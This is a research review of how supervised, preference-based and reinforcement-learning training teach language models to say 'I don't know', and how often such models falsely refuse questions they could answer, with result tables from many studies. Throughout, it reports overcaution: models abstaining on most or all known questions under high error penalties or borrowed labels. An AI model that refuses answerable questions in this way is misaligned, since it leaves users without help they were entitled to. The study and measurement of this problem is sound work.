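Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, proposed reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), which builds preference pairs automatically from a model's own answers. They sampled several answers per question from Llama-2-7b-chat and chose the type of pair based on how many were correct.

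| Sampled answers | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Some correct | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| None correct | Refusal | Wrong answer |

With a threshold of 1.0, Cheng and colleagues rank a refusal above a wrong answer if even one sampled answer is wrong. RLKF ranks the refusal higher only when every sampled answer is wrong, so its pairs give the model less reason to refuse questions it sometimes gets right.

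When recorded answers are not available, RLKF ranks an answer above a refusal if more than half of the model's samples give that answer. Otherwise, it ranks the refusal higher. This penalises a justified refusal when most samples repeat the same mistake.

Xu and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model for PPO, then tested it on new pairs from simple arithmetic and from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. On known questions, the reward model ranked the correct answer above the refusal in 88.4% of the arithmetic pairs but only 70.6% of the GSM8K pairs. In the other 29% of GSM8K pairs, PPO would push the language model towards refusing a question it could answer, even though the pairs were designed to prevent this.

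On the TriviaQA development set, RLKF cut errors by more than half:

| Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no system prompt | 58.9% | 38.8% | 2.3% |
| Starting model, cautious system prompt | 42.4% | 36.3% | 21.3% |
| RLKF | 50.1% | 18.1% | 31.8% |

The cautious prompt, which tells the model not to share false information, lowered the share of correct answers by 16.5 points and the share of wrong answers by only 2.5 points. RLKF lowered correct answers by 8.8 points and wrong answers by 20.7, so a much larger share of its refusals replaced wrong answers.

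These totals allow a false abstention rate anywhere from 0 to 54%. Xu and colleagues say they can't determine how many questions a model could answer but refuses. They could have estimated this number by comparing the trained model's replies with the starting model's, question by question, as Yang and colleagues did.

The study compares RLKF with supervised training only on maths. Each cell gives the correct, wrong and refused shares in per cent.

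| Model | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no system prompt | 36.1 / 59.4 / 4.5 | 24.6 / 73.8 / 1.6 |
| Supervised | 52.4 / 37.8 / 9.8 | 4.7 / 15.5 / 79.8 |
| RLKF | 31.9 / 11.9 / 56.2 | 17.0 / 40.4 / 42.6 |

On arithmetic, supervised training preserved correct answers better than RLKF. The supervised model answered more questions correctly than it had before training and refused few, while the RLKF model refused more than half.

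On GSM8K, the supervised model refused four problems out of five, and its refusals were poorly chosen, since it correctly answered 23% of the problems it attempted, compared with 25% for the starting model. If neither trained model solved any problems the starting model had missed, and both refused every problem they no longer answered correctly, the false abstention rates would be about 81% for supervised training and 31% for RLKF.

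Xu and colleagues trained the supervised model only on arithmetic, while RLKF also used 3,000 GSM8K problems without their answers. They attribute the supervised result to overfitting, but because the training data differed, the comparison can't show whether training on preference pairs carries over to new kinds of question better than training on supervised examples.

### Later comparisons on factual questions

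*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used both R-Tuning and RLKF as baselines for its own method. It labeled the R-Tuning training questions leniently, making "I don't know" the target only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. The table gives the share of correct responses, then the share of wrong ones, on Natural Questions without retrieved documents.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
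|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.9 / 49.2 | 27.7 / 60.1 |
| Supervised, no refusals | 30.8 / 69.2 | 25.3 / 74.7 |
| R-Tuning | 25.9 / 42.5 | 11.7 / 12.6 |
| RLKF | 33.2 / 37.9 | 22.2 / 37.9 |

For Llama, RLKF produces 7.3 points more correct answers than R-Tuning and 4.6 points fewer errors. Greater willingness to answer can't explain both differences. Some of the advantage probably comes from avoiding the way supervised training made the answers themselves worse, because supervised training without refusals had already lowered Llama's score by 13.1 points.

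With Qwen, RLKF raises correct answers by 10.5 points and errors by 25.3 points. The model attempts far more questions but gets a smaller share of those it attempts right, 37% instead of 48%.

R-Tuning lost at least 41% of the starting Llama model's correct answers and at least 58% of Qwen's. RLKF lost at least 24% and 20%, respectively. These losses include answers that became wrong. The false abstention rate remains very uncertain. For Llama, it could be anywhere from 0 to 72% with R-Tuning and from 0 to 66% with RLKF.

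RLKF also kept more correct answers than R-Tuning on the study's three other question sets, for both models. But when the researchers supplied retrieved documents in training and testing, R-Tuning answered more correctly, averaging 40.1% with Llama and 37.7% with Qwen over the four sets, compared with 37.0% and 31.3% for RLKF. RLKF made fewer errors in both cases.

How many correct answers a model loses in supervised training also depends on what it learns to write. Wei and colleagues used supervised training on each model's own reasoning, choosing reasoning that ended in the right answer or, for questions the model never got right, in "I don't know". On Natural Questions, Qwen then answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and 49.6% wrongly, both better than the starting model. Llama still answered 40.4% correctly but refused only about 8%.

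Li and colleagues used better and worse replies differently, through contrastive learning. The model represents each question and reply internally as a list of numbers. Alongside ordinary supervised training, contrastive learning moves the representation of a question with its recorded answer closer to that of the better reply and away from that of the worse one. For known questions, the worse reply is "I don't know".

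Each cell gives the correct share, then the rightly refused share.

| Model and test | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 28.0 / 45.2 | 37.3 / 40.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 32.8 / 27.5 | 21.8 / 45.4 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 31.4 / 40.8 | 24.4 / 49.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 4.8 / 65.4 | 9.3 / 67.7 |

The sum of the two shares rises in all four comparisons, but the share of correct answers falls in two of them. So even a method that marks false abstentions as bad can leave a model with fewer correct answers.

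A further experiment on TriviaQA with Llama tested parts of the method separately. With only the contrastive term for known questions, which penalises "I don't know", the model answered 28.7% correctly, barely more than the supervised model's 28.0%. With only the term for questions it sometimes got right, which prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, it answered 36.5% correctly. Most of the gain thus seems to come from teaching the model to answer questions it is unsure of.

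Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu, a family of open models, at successive stages of ordinary post-training, which isn't designed specifically to teach abstention. In most of their scenarios, the models tended to get better at both detecting unanswerable questions and answering the others correctly during supervised training, and again during DPO. Because DPO was applied after supervised training, these results show what it adds to supervised training but not which method works better alone.

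### When DPO removes the abstentions

The clearest results against DPO come from vision-language models. Song and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with supervised examples and with three preference methods: DPO, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). Their DPO started from the supervised model and had no added supervised term. CPO also trains on pairs of replies but needs no reference model. ORPO adds a term to the supervised loss that raises the odds of the better reply relative to the worse one.

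The researchers tested each model with the question and image alone, then added two example replies and an instruction allowing "I don't know". Sixty percent of the test questions count as known. Each cell gives the share of questions answered correctly, then the share rightly refused.

| Training | 7B, question only | 13B, question only | 7B, with examples | 13B, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
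| Starting model | 45.8 / 1.8 | 49.9 / 4.3 | 45.5 / 12.4 | 49.6 / 19.8 |
| Supervised | 34.4 / 32.7 | 34.4 / 39.1 | 27.6 / 36.8 | 27.5 / 39.8 |
| DPO | 51.9 / 5.5 | 50.2 / 6.7 | 45.3 / 17.8 | 49.7 / 21.4 |
| CPO | 44.4 / 13.9 | 44.9 / 19.0 | 42.8 / 24.5 | 43.7 / 30.3 |
| ORPO | 45.9 / 14.1 | 45.8 / 20.4 | 40.0 / 26.5 | 42.7 / 33.9 |

Given only the question, the supervised 7B model refused 82% of unknown questions. After DPO, it refused only 14%. Assuming the DPO model refuses known questions no more often than unknown ones, its false abstention rate is probably below 14% too. But it has hardly learned to abstain, since it answers 86% of unknown questions.

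The missing supervised term may be part of the reason, since ORPO includes one and kept more of the refusals. But CPO kept about as many as ORPO, so the missing term can't be the only factor.

In Song and colleagues' results, the supervised model leads when given the question alone. Its truthful rate is 67.1% at 7B, compared with 60.0% for ORPO, and 73.5% at 13B, compared with 66.2% for ORPO and 56.9% for DPO. With the instruction and examples, ORPO overtakes it at both sizes, and DPO does so only at 13B. Song and colleagues conclude that preference methods offer a better balance than supervised training, but they describe ORPO's 60.0% as the leading result for the 7B model given the question alone, which is inconsistent with their table.

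A test on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, gives better evidence that preference pairs can help a model separate known questions from unknown ones. The researchers did not train the models on this set, and half of its questions count as known. With the instruction and examples, the supervised 7B model answered 24.0% correctly and rightly refused 35.5%. ORPO reached 28.1% and 35.7%, and CPO 26.8% and 35.8%, so both answered more questions correctly without losing right refusals. DPO had the most correct answers, 33.9%, but rightly refused only 26.2%. The preference models had three more passes of training than the supervised one, which may explain some of their gains.

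DPO's effect also varies between models. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* measured how often models refused when the image lacked the evidence needed to answer. Refusal rates were 84 to 95% after supervised training or ORPO. After DPO, the rate was 88.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but 40.4% for InternVL3-2B and 31.1% for InternVL3-8B. The study detected no false refusals on its set of ordinary answerable questions, so the InternVL models' lower refusal rates after DPO brought no measurable benefit.

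## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining: how the rate changes with the penalty for errors

A reward gives each reply a number, whereas a preference pair only marks which of two replies is better. These numbers determine how sure a model should be before it answers. On competition maths, increasing the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 10 raised the false abstention rate from about 2% to 29%. On medical exam questions, a penalty of just 5 raised it to about 90%. On short factual questions, changing the reward hardly changed how often models abstained.

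### The break-even rule

The usual reward has three levels: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for an error. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

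As the penalty for errors rises, the reward favours more of the abstentions that are counted as false. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 3. Answering scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, so the reward favours "I don't know". Under the single-answer rule, this question has a 70% chance of counting as known, which would make the abstention false. If all ten samples must be correct, the chance is only 3%.

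The next table shows how much this matters for a hypothetical model that follows the reward perfectly and whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Its false abstention rate is the square of the accuracy needed under the single-answer rule, and that accuracy raised to the eleventh power under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed to answer | False abstention rate, single answer | False abstention rate, ten out of ten |
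|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 75% | 56% | 4% |
| 9 | 90% | 81% | 31% |

Real models probably have more questions that they nearly always or almost never get right, which would make the intended rates lower.

For a model with accuracy p, the break-even penalty is p ÷ (1 − p). Above that, answering every question scores worse than abstaining on every question. Some studies instead fix the score for a wrong answer at −1 and vary the score for abstaining, a, which is equivalent to setting the penalty λ to (1 + a) ÷ (1 − a).

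### Just above and far above break-even

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the GSM8K maths problems with four different penalties for wrong answers. The prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know". They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to each question (eight here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

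Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, which gives a break-even penalty of 2.34. It abstained on 2% of 500 held-out problems. The table shows how often it abstained on the same problems after 100 training steps.

| Penalty λ | Multiple of break-even | Accuracy needed to answer | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
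| 2.9 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

When the penalty for errors was 1.25 times break-even, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight samples before training, and on 1% of those it had solved in six or more. The false abstention rate is therefore 1% if only the second group counts as known.

Training made the model better at maths, and within 40 steps it was right on more than 75% of the training problems it answered. It had started below 75%, the accuracy it needed for answering to earn more reward than abstaining, so without this improvement it might have been expected to stop answering. Skipping hard problems probably doesn't fully explain the rise, because in one run with the smallest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained, its accuracy still rose from 71% to 79%.

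With the penalty at four times break-even, the model needed 90% accuracy but reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other. Its answers then disappeared from the training samples, between steps 40 and 80 in the first run and 40 and 50 in the second. When every sampled reply is an abstention, GRPO has no answers to reinforce.

Both of these models abstained on every held-out problem that the starting model had solved in all eight samples, so the false abstention rate is 100% even under this strict rule. The reward did not favour all of those abstentions, because although some of the problems may have had a success rate below 90%, many were probably above it. In the runs below break-even, by contrast, the models still answered most of the problems where their chance of being right had been too low to justify answering. Whether a model abstained seems to have depended more on its overall accuracy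 than on the individual problem.

These are results from one small model, with a single run at each of the two middle penalties and none between 2.9 and 9.4.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a remedy on a different task, in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts. They first used a reward that strongly favoured attempting a checkable answer, then reduced that reward once the model had improved. By the end of three such runs, the model attempted a checkable answer on 78 to 82% of the relevant problems, compared with 20 to 47% when the lower reward applied from the start. The equivalent for abstention would be starting with a small penalty for errors and raising it later, but they did not try this.

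### The same penalty on maths and medical questions

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty. They used Qwen3.5-4B for the two hardest levels of MATH, which contains competition problems, and Qwen3-1.7B for MedMCQA, which contains four-option medical exam questions. They also tested the medical models on MedQA, which has longer questions based on patient cases.

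For each penalty, they listed the questions on which the model abstained in at least half of 16 samples. They then checked how often a model trained with no penalty, which almost never abstains, answered those questions correctly. This gives an estimate:

False abstention rate = questions abstained on × no-penalty model's accuracy on them ÷ no-penalty model's correct answers overall

On MATH, the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 878 problems. The no-penalty model answered 75.2% of these correctly, or about 660. It answered about 2,246 problems correctly in total, so the model trained with the penalty abstained on 29% of the problems that the no-penalty model got right.

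| Questions | Penalty λ | Accuracy needed | Questions abstained on | No-penalty accuracy on those | False abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 50% | 154 of 2,538 | 33.6% | 2% |
| MATH | 2 | 67% | 200 | 41.4% | 4% |
| MATH | 5 | 83% | 321 | 54.8% | 8% |
| MATH | 10 | 91% | 878 | 75.2% | 29% |
| MedMCQA | 1 | 50% | 2,020 of 4,183 | 37.6% | 36% |
| MedMCQA | 2 | 67% | 3,448 | 43.6% | 72% |
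| MedMCQA | 5 | 83% | 3,958 | 47.6% | 90% |
| MedQA | 1 | 50% | 292 of 1,273 | 36.0% | 16% |
| MedQA | 2 | 67% | 985 | 45.3% | 67% |
| MedQA | 5 | 83% | 1,229 | 51.0% | 94% |

The rates measure the share of correct answers lost by adding the penalty to reinforcement learning. The baseline is a model trained the same way without the penalty, not the starting model.

A penalty of 5 has different effects because the models differ in accuracy. Without a penalty, they answered 88.5% of MATH problems correctly, 50.1% of MedMCQA and 52.5% of MedQA. Their break-even penalties are therefore about 7.7, 1.0 and 1.1, so a penalty of 5 is below break-even for maths but about five times break-even for medicine. The medical accuracy figures also include lucky guesses. If the no-penalty model guessed at random whenever it didn't know, about a third of its correct MedMCQA answers were lucky guesses.

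Mohamadi and colleagues point out that abstaining was the better choice on average in every row. On the 878 MATH problems, for example, the no-penalty model's answers would have averaged about −1.7 with a penalty of 10. But some individual abstentions were still mistakes under the reward.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With a penalty of 10 for errors, the reward favours answering when the model's accuracy is above 91%. The model trained without a penalty solved three example puzzles in at least 98% of attempts, yet the model trained with the penalty abstained on them in 69 to 78% of attempts. On two others, which the no-penalty model solved in 86 to 88% of attempts, the penalised model always abstained, which the reward favours. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the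 behaviour, so the examples don't show how common each kind of abstention is.

Many abstentions on the puzzles also depended on chance. The model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers asked it again after each abstention, for up to 64 attempts in total, it solved 92.5% and abstained on 0.5%. About 79% of the answers that replaced abstentions were therefore correct, well above the 50% needed to make answering worthwhile. This probably overstates the model's accuracy, since it could still abstain on any attempt. Forcing it to answer the first time might have produced more errors.

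The researchers read 44 abstentions. In 59% of them, the model gave effort as a reason, for instance by saying that the puzzle was taking too long. The prompt had told the model to abstain if it could not reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens.

### When models stop answering altogether

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the score for abstaining instead of the penalty for errors. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on about 8,000 MedMCQA questions, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The next table converts their scores to penalties and compares their results with those from the other two studies. The break-even penalty is based on the starting model's accuracy for Jha and colleagues and for GSM8K, and on the no-penalty model's accuracy for the rest.

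| Model and questions | Study | Break-even penalty | Abstention rate at each penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, MedMCQA | Jha and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.3: 0%; 0.6: 7%; 1: 78%; 1.9: 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA | Jha and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.3: 0%; 0.6: 7%; 1: 16%; 1.9: 41% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MedMCQA | Mohamadi and colleagues | 1.0 | 1: 46%; 2: 79%; 5: 93%; 10: 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | Bottman and Oblomkov | 2.3 | 0.6: 1–3%; 1.9: 3%; 2.9: 6%; 9.4: at least 99% |
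| Qwen3 1.7B, logic puzzles | Mohamadi and colleagues | about 5 | 1: 20%; 10: 33%; 20: 100% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | Mohamadi and colleagues | 7.7 | 1: 6%; 2: 8%; 5: 13%; 10: 34% |

No model in the table stopped answering below its break-even penalty. Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% as the penalty passed break-even. At about twice break-even, Granite abstained on everything, while the puzzle model still answered two thirds of the puzzles. The puzzle model answered none at four times break-even. The break-even penalty is a useful warning level, but it does not predict exactly when a model will stop answering.

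A model can also recover from near-total abstention if training continues, so a run stopped too early can look like a collapse. With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around training step 80. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of easy puzzles but still on more than 95% of hard ones.

According to a caption in the puzzle study's appendix, abstention is near zero for penalties up to 5. This conflicts with the main text and with the 19.5% measured at a penalty of 1.

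Jha and colleagues report only overall percentages, from about 100 test questions, so each could be off by about 10 points. These percentages still put bounds on the false abstention rate. Granite got 46.8% of the questions right before training and answered only about 22% after training with a penalty of 1, so it must have abstained on at least 53% of the questions it had previously gotten right. For Qwen3 with a penalty of 1.9, the rate could be between about 13% and 61%.

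Granite behaved differently on MATH, where it had to write its own answers. Before training, it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies, and after reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.6 it never did. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, since training can't reward a reply the model doesn't produce.

To get around this, they first used supervised training, with "I don't know" as the target for questions the model had got wrong. After this warm-up and reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1, Granite abstained on 96% of the MATH problems and solved 1.9%, compared with 49.6% originally. It therefore abstained on at least 92% of the problems it had originally solved. The warm-up also seems to have made it worse at maths. With a penalty of 0.03, it abstained on only 5% of problems but solved just 25%. That puts its break-even penalty at about 0.4, so a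 penalty of 1 was far too high for it.

### Factual questions, where the penalty made little difference

TruthRL uses the three-level reward with a penalty of 1. Its false abstention rates on factual questions ranged from 3.6% to 39.5%, depending mostly on the starting model's accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained the same three models with abstention scores equivalent to penalties of 0.33 and 3. They also tested R-Tuning and UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of an abstention during training. The table averages the results over three models and three question sets.

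| Training | Accuracy needed | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | – | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0% |
| TruthRL, penalty 0.33 | 25% | 41.7% | 13.7% | 44.6% |
| TruthRL, penalty 1 | 50% | 42.2% | 13.7% | 44.2% |
| TruthRL, penalty 3 | 75% | 41.5% | 13.9% | 44.6% |
| R-Tuning (supervised) | – | 31.0% | 11.7% | 57.3% |
| UCPO | varies | 29.5% | 11.9% | 58.6% |

The accuracy needed for answering to be worthwhile tripled, but the models abstained equally often on average. The abstention rate varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, so the stable average isn't the result of large changes in opposite directions cancelling out.

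One possible reason is that these models get most questions either almost always right or almost always wrong. The starting models correctly answered only 8 to 29% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained with a penalty of 1. Nearly all of those averages are below 25%, so abstaining would usually be the right choice at any of the three penalties.

But with a penalty of 3, the models were right on only 61 to 71% of the Natural Questions and PopQA questions they answered, so on average they would have scored better by abstaining. Training may have made them overconfident, because it repeated the same questions eight times, and they were probably more accurate on those than on new ones.

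At very small penalties, the models abstained too much. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything when an abstention scored the same as a wrong answer. Raising the score for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 made its answer rate drop abruptly, and further increases had little effect. A score of −0.9 corresponds to a penalty of 0.05, at which a model should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, the starting model had been right on 8 to 14% of the questions on which the trained model abstained. If the model abstained on similar questions at a penalty of 0.05, many of its false abstentions lowered its expected reward.

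Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite another study that attributes this pattern to a fading training signal. A fading signal could explain why models get stuck at one abstention rate, but not why the maths and medical models responded so much more to the penalty.

TruthRL's rate of correct answers was about 11 points higher than R-Tuning's, and its rate of wrong answers was only 2 points higher. As noted earlier, this study's R-Tuning setup favours TruthRL.

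UCPO shows that reinforcement learning does not always have this advantage. On Natural Questions, the two Qwen models answered so few questions after UCPO that they must have abstained on more than half of those they had known. After TruthRL with a penalty of 1, they abstained on 19% and 20% of the questions they had known. On PopQA, the same models answered about twice as many questions after UCPO as after TruthRL, but 61 to 72% of their answers after UCPO were wrong.

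### Studies that count answerable questions instead

*Abstain-R1* uses a different reward because its training data mix answerable questions with ones that lack necessary information or contain a contradiction. On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores −1. On an unanswerable question, an abstention scores 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explains what is missing. Any reply can earn an extra point for correct formatting.

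The penalty for abstaining on an answerable question affects how readily the model should abstain, because it can't identify answerable questions with certainty. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of getting a question right if it is answerable, and could explain the problem if it is not. With no penalty, abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 33%. A penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 60%.

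The results with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct follow this pattern. The first supervised row shows the model that reinforcement learning started from. The second shows a model whose supervised training also included the questions used for reinforcement learning, with reasoning written by a larger model.

| Training | Abstains on answerable questions | Correct on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions |
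|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.8% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Supervised | 17.3% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Supervised, with added questions | 24.1% | 47.1% | 78.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty for abstaining | 36.2% | 46.1% | 82.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.5 | 22.8% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 1 | 20.4% | 57.2% | 68.1% |

Adding the full penalty cut abstentions on answerable questions from 36.2% to 20.4% and raised correct answers by 11 points, but the model also abstained on fewer of the unanswerable questions. With the full penalty, it abstained on slightly more answerable questions than the first supervised model and slightly fewer than the second, so neither reinforcement learning nor supervised training is clearly better on this measure.

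The false abstention rate is unknown because the dataset's labels, rather than the starting model's answers, determine which questions count as answerable. The starting model got less than half of the answerable questions right. The rate would be 42% if the final model abstained only on questions the starting model got right, and zero if it abstained on none of them.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the three-level reward depend on the difficulty of each question. The method strengthens the training signal for abstaining when most of the attempted answers in a GRPO group are wrong, and weakens the signal when most are right. This should discourage abstentions on questions the model can answer.

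In one paper, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were trained on 656 questions and tested on AbstentionBench. In the comparison of different adjustment strengths, accuracy on questions with recorded answers was 72.6% with the adjustment and 72.7% without it. The paper reports F1 scores for abstention but not the false abstention rate, which is how often the models abstained on questions they had known. If the adjustment did reduce false abstentions, it did not lead to more correct answers overall.

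The study also includes supervised and preference-trained versions of Llama. On one set that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the DPO version had an accuracy of 69.6%, while the others scored above 87%. Pan, Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to DPO making the model abstain too often. In the image studies, DPO had the opposite effect and removed most abstentions.

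## What in the training data raises or lowers the rate

Supervised training has no penalty for errors like the one in reinforcement learning, so the labels on the training questions determine how sure a model should be before it answers. The more questions researchers label as unknown, the more the trained model refuses, including questions it could have answered. The false abstention rate of Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 43% to as much as 81% when researchers trained it on labels made for a different model. The evidence about other features of the data is weaker, and the experiments behind one popular explanation, that similar questions carry opposite labels, do not fit it well.

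### The knowledge threshold

Yang and colleagues varied the knowledge threshold for Absolute, their variant that uses one fixed apology for every unknown question. As the threshold rose, the model abstained more often, both on questions it could not answer and on questions it could. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate supervised model at each threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that higher thresholds led to fewer correct answers and more correct refusals.

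The hindsight relabelling model learned from all the thresholds at once. At each threshold, its shares of correct answers and correct refusals were close to those of the model trained at that threshold alone, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of separate training runs.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a high threshold makes a model more truthful, because it increases the combined share of correct answers and right refusals. But at a threshold of 1.0, some of the refusals counted as right are for questions the model answers correctly nine times in ten.

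Raising the threshold also adds refusals to the training data, and the sweeps do not separate the effects of these two changes. Yang and colleagues balanced their training questions to keep the model from refusing too often or too rarely, but they did not compare this balance with any other.

The clearest evidence of how much labels matter comes from Yang and colleagues, who added 284 MMLU questions to the training data. Both models trained on the same questions with different targets, and over-conservativeness on MMLU was then 5.30% for Confidence-Verb but 44.61% for Multisample. Confidence-Verb treats a question as known if at least one of ten samples is right, which would happen 94% of the time for a model guessing blindly among four options. Its added examples therefore probably contained very few refusals, while Multisample's contained one for every wrong sample.

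### Why one study reports 10% and another 43%

On TriviaQA, the Absolute model abstained on 9.94% of its known questions, and the supervised model from Cheng and colleagues abstained on 42.7% of its own. Both started from Llama 2 chat models, but the studies differ in at least seven ways.

| Feature | Yang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 13B | 7B | Tested: small effect in the first study |
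| Knowledge threshold | 0.1 | 1.0 | Tested: a higher threshold brings more refusals |
| Refusals in the training data | about 25% (inferred) | about 55% (as in the test set) | Tested only together with the threshold |
| Training questions | 8,000 | 78,899 | Conjecture |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | Mostly conjecture |
| Passes over the data | 2 | up to 10 | A repeat with 2 passes gave similar results |
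| Known test question | right in one answer | right in ten of ten | Arithmetic rules it out as the main cause |

Model size explains little of the gap, since Confidence-Verb's rate differed by less than one point between the 7B and 13B models.

The definition of a known question does not explain it either, because the model from Cheng and colleagues would have a rate far above 10% under the looser definition too. It answered only 34.57% of the test questions. Before training, the same 7B model got 54.0% of TriviaQA right in a single answer, according to Zhu, Ma and colleagues, or 69.07%, according to Yang and colleagues. Even if every question it still answered was one it got right before, it must have refused at least 36% of the questions it used to get right, based on the first figure, or 50%, based on the second.

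The number of passes also seems unimportant, because Li and colleagues got nearly the same result with only two.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, was 100 times higher in the second study. Neither study varied it on its own. One hint of its effect is that the hindsight relabelling model used a fifth of the supervised model's learning rate and still had an estimated false abstention rate of about 44%. That learning rate was still 20 times the one Yang and colleagues used, so a much lower one might give a different result.

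This leaves the threshold and the resulting share of refusals in the training data as the best-supported explanation, but they may not explain all 33 points. Refusals were probably the target in about half of Multisample's examples, close to the share in the second study, but its rate on TriviaQA was 15.89%, only 6 points above Absolute's. The larger training set, the higher learning rate or the prompt may account for the rest.

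The share of refusals in the training data does not by itself predict how often a model refuses. In the CRaFT experiments, refusals made up 80% of the data (four for each answered example), and Llama 2 7B refused 40% of the TriviaQA test questions after standard refusal-aware tuning. Cheng and colleagues trained the same starting model on data with a smaller share of refusals, and it refused 65% of those questions. Zhu, Ma and colleagues used the same ratio for CRaFT and for the standard method, so their comparison of the two cannot show how the ratio affects refusals.

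### Labels made for another model

A question that one model cannot answer may be easy for another. To test how much this matters, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on two datasets built from the answers of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat.

| Source of training labels | Answered correctly | Wrongly refused | False abstention rate | Unknown questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
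| Llama 2 7B itself | 28.57% | 19.24% | 43% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.35% | 27.68% | 61% | 92% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 8.85% | 36.37% | 81% | 97% |

The rates in the table are the wrongly refused share divided by 45.05%, the share of test questions that Llama itself knew. This calculation is valid only if the test labels remained Llama's own. Cheng and colleagues describe building new training sets, not new test sets, and the results are consistent with that. The model trained on Baichuan's labels wrongly refused 36.37% of the test questions and answered another 10.56%, so between 36.37% and 46.93% of the test questions must be labeled "known". Llama's 45.05% is within that range.

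Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs labels based on its own knowledge. The experiment supports this as practical advice, but it does not separate the effect of mismatched knowledge from other differences in the data. The borrowed datasets also contained more refusals, and their correct answers came from the other model, so they may have included facts that Llama had not learned.

The refusal rates suggest that the extra refusals in the training data caused most of the increase in unnecessary refusals. The measure d′, which describes how well refusals separate unknown questions from known ones, was about 1.2 with Llama's own labels, 1.1 with Mistral's and 1.0 with Baichuan's. With the borrowed labels, the model became slightly worse at telling the two groups apart and much more likely to refuse both. Training on borrowed labels while keeping the original share of refusals would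 show how much the label mismatch matters.

### Model size

Cheng and colleagues also applied their supervised method to larger Llama 2 chat models. The 7B model wrongly refused 19.24% of all questions, the 13B model 17.45% and the 70B model 10.78%. Each model has its own set of known questions. A larger model knows more, so the same percentage would mean a lower false abstention rate.

The published results give a range for the false abstention rate of the larger models. The 13B model rightly refused 41.43% of the questions, so it knew the answers to at most 58.57%. It knew more than the 7B model, which knew 45.05%. The 13B model wrongly refused 17.45% of the questions, and dividing that by each of these limits gives a false abstention rate between 30% and 39%. The same calculation gives 14% to 24% for the 70B model. The rate therefore fell with each increase in model size, starting from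 43% for the 7B model.

Models of different sizes also differ in their training data, because a larger model answers more questions correctly in all ten attempts and so has fewer refusals to train on. Cheng and colleagues also chose the final 70B model differently, because the choice of when to stop training affected its rate. The version with the lowest validation loss tended to refuse many known questions, so they used the version from the last pass instead. They suspect that the 70B model's earlier alignment training caused these refusals.

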